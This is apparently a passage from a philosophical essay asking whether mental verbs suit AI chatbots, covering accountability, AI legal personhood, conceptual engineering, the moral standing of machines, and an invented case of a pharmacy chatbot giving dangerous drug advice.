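Some writers advise against using mental verbs for machines at all. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) ask people to describe chatbots as products and to write that a chatbot "produced inconsistent outputs", not that it changed its mind. In Tech Policy Press, Emily Bender and Nanna Inie recommend asking what a system is "good for", because asking what it is "good at" suggests that it has skills. Glessmer passes on similar advice from a 2026 paper by Inie, Zukerman and Bender,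 who would replace "ChatGPT assisted students" with "the students used ChatGPT".

One worry is that mental verbs make machines sound more reliable than they are. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji describe a mother who asked ChatGPT to report what had gone wrong after her son's conversations with it became manic and delusional. It produced long replies in the language of self-criticism. A chatbot can produce a convincing confession without access to the causes of the failure, but someone who believes ChatGPT was reflecting on its mistakes may take such a reply as an explanation of what happened.

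Ibrahim and Cheng cite research that links seeing AI as humanlike with misplaced trust and inflated expectations. But the experiment by Hou and colleagues suggests that wording alone has little effect, at least in the short term, so this link doesn't show that the verbs cause these problems.

The advice can also mislead, because Williams and Tobin-Miyaji state as fact that generative AI cannot understand anything, which is the point in dispute.

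Their other main worry is responsibility. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* warns that saying a system "decided" makes responsibility seem more ambiguous than saying a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji think this ambiguity suits AI companies, some of which face lawsuits over suicides and homicides linked to chatbots.

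Avoiding mental verbs doesn't solve this problem, because "the chatbot produced inconsistent outputs" leaves out the company just as "the chatbot changed its mind" does. Mental verbs also don't usually excuse anyone. If a guard dog mistakes the postman for a burglar, people say the dog made a mistake and still blame its owner. The best of the suggested replacements, such as "the students used ChatGPT", help because they describe what people did.

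The comparison with the dog is only partly reassuring, because everyone knows who is responsible for a dog's actions, while courts and legislatures are still deciding who is responsible for a chatbot's. Until they decide, careless wording could do more harm.

### Rights and legal personhood

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV raised a similar concern about the law at a Vatican meeting of AI experts. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and leaving people who are harmed "to confront a faceless entity" (Arab News, *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'*). He also said that these systems have no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain.

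His warning about responsibility doesn't depend on that claim about experience. Even if a machine felt pain, its maker might escape blame by claiming that the machine was legally responsible. The warning also gives us no reason to deny that machines think, since chimpanzees can solve problems without being legally liable for the harm they cause.

One reply is that companies are legal persons too, and people who suffer harm already have to seek redress from them. The law makes this tolerable by requiring companies to name their directors and pay damages out of their assets. A legislature could make similar demands of AI systems and their owners. Legal personhood therefore need not hide the people responsible, but it easily could if the system owned nothing. AP's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* reports that the Pope thought the principles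 were already known and that the most urgent need was for institutions to put them into practice. If he is right, changing the vocabulary won't be enough to keep people responsible for what their machines do.

### Improving a concept or keeping it working

Philosophers usually describe conceptual engineering as an attempt to improve concepts. For example, Kate Manne proposed a new account of misogyny because she thought it would serve people better than the usual one. Hopster and Löhr argue that when a new technology unsettles a concept, people often aim instead to preserve the function it had before, which Hopster and Löhr call adaptation.

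Doctors, for example, had no need for the concept of brain death until mechanical ventilators left them unsure how to treat some patients. Introducing it improved on that confusion, but not obviously on the situation before ventilators. Adaptation can also mean defending an old concept against pressure to change it.

If we apply this to "thinking", people who want to include machines have to show that their concept would serve the same purpose now as the earlier one did in 1950, not that it is better. In 1950 the word could convey both understanding and responsibility, because the people who understood a solution could also answer for it. If someone is told that a language model did the thinking, they may be entitled to infer only one of these, or neither.

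One option is to reserve "thinking" for beings that can answer for what they think. Writers who advise against using mental verbs for machines are in effect proposing something like this. Saying that something thinks would then still imply that it can be held responsible. But engineers would still have to distinguish a model that works out an answer from one that retrieves it, and they would probably invent new words to replace "reasons" and "remembers".

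Another option would be to say that machines think, but to stop inferring that anyone will answer for the result unless someone names a responsible person. This would keep a useful word, though people might start speaking this way before they stopped making the inference. This option seems better for "reasons" and "works out", which people use mainly to explain how someone reached an answer. The case for restricting "judges" and "decides" is stronger, because people often use those words to find out whom to hold responsible.

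But a concept's purpose doesn't settle what is true. A hospital might find it convenient to call every unconscious patient dead, but the patients would still be alive. People may also want different things from the same concept. Hopster and Löhr expect the makers of companion robots to favour a conception of love on which their robots really love people. AI companies have a similar interest in a broad sense of "reasoning", so the sense that suits them best may prevail.

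### Thinking and moral standing

Some people may hesitate to call machines thinkers because they fear having to give them rights as well. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, describe a case that tests whether one leads to the other. There is only enough power for either an AI that says it is conscious and afraid of death or the incubator of a baby born at 36 weeks, who can't say anything. Bekkers and Ciaunica would unplug the AI, because they believe that only living things can be subjects of experience and that switching it off therefore wouldn't harm it.

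Most people would presumably save the baby too, even if they thought the AI reasoned much better. This suggests that they don't base moral standing on how well something reasons. It is weaker evidence that the AI has no moral standing at all, because most people would also choose the baby over a dog without concluding that dogs don't matter. To show that the AI has none, Bekkers and Ciaunica have to rely on their theory that experience requires a living body.

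Cappelen and Dever argue that a machine can have wellbeing because it has goals, whether or not it is conscious. They hold that ChatGPT wants to answer questions well, and that a creature's life goes better or worse depending partly on whether it achieves its goals. Deleting ChatGPT, or even asking it deliberately confused questions, would therefore by default make its "life" go less well. They answer the objection that nothing changes for ChatGPT when it fails by arguing that a person's life can go worse after her death if her projects fail. They add that the wellbeing of language models might count for very little compared with ours.

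If they are right, a machine that pursues goals could have moral standing without feeling anything. But the thermostat in McCarthy's example has a goal too, and nobody thinks it is harmed when a stuck valve frustrates that goal. Cappelen and Dever could say that the thermostat's goal is too simple to matter. But they allow even a passing goal, such as winning a game with a user, to affect ChatGPT's wellbeing, so they would have to explain why goals much more trivial than staying alive matter in its case. The comparison with a dead person doesn't help much, because she once cared about her projects. Unless ChatGPT cares about answering questions, its failures seem bad only for the people who wanted answers.

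McCarthy separated problem-solving from moral standing. He thought a machine could be arbitrarily good at solving problems without having the beliefs about others' welfare that would make its actions open to moral judgement. He also doubted that anyone should build machines that could legitimately have rights, a position that would make little sense for an AI researcher if every intelligent machine had to have rights.

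If thinking doesn't require feeling, calling a machine a thinker doesn't settle how we should treat it. If Harnad is right that thinking is itself felt, calling a machine a thinker is a much more serious step, because taken literally it means that the machine has experiences.

### A medical mistake described in two ways

In an invented case, a pharmacy chain offers its customers a chatbot. A woman tells it that she takes warfarin, a drug that reduces blood clotting, and its answers to several questions take this into account. Later in the conversation she asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and the chatbot replies that it is safe for her. In fact, taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding, and she ends up in hospital.

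A report with mental verbs might read: "The chatbot knew that she was taking warfarin, but it forgot, decided that ibuprofen was safe and told her so."

A report that doesn't describe the model as thinking might read: "The pharmacy chain gave customers access to a language model that it had not tested on conversations like this one. The customer entered the word 'warfarin' and later a question about ibuprofen. The model generated text that described ibuprofen as safe for her."

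The first report can help an investigator find the fault. If the chatbot forgot about the warfarin, it should give the right warning when a customer mentions both drugs in the same message. If it still calls ibuprofen safe, it may never have known that the combination is dangerous. "The model generated text" describes both faults, so it doesn't help to distinguish them. They may need different repairs, and an investigator can begin to tell them apart with this test, without examining the model's internal workings.

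But "forgot" also makes the failure sound like a doctor's lapse, which would normally affect one patient. If the model tends to lose track of drugs that customers mentioned earlier, it may give the same bad advice to thousands of people. It may also apologise when the woman complains, and readers who think of it as forgetful may expect it to be more careful with the next customer, though it probably won't be unless somebody changes it. Worst of all, the first report leaves out the pharmacy chain.

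The second report makes it natural to ask why the chain hadn't tested such conversations and who approved the chatbot, because its opening sentence mentions the chain, not because it avoids mental verbs. Without that sentence, it would leave the company out too. The second report also makes the woman's trust harder to understand. The chatbot had taken her warfarin into account several times, so she had some reason to expect it to do so again.

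Investigators could write both that the chain had not tested whether the chatbot kept track of customers' medicines and that the chatbot knew about the danger but failed to apply what it knew. Anyone who objects to "knew" could write instead that the chatbot gave the right warning when both drugs appeared in one message. Investigators might then try brand names, other painkillers and questions in Spanish. "Knew" would be a convenient summary if the chatbot gave the right warning every time, but if it did so only in some cases, listing those cases would be safer.
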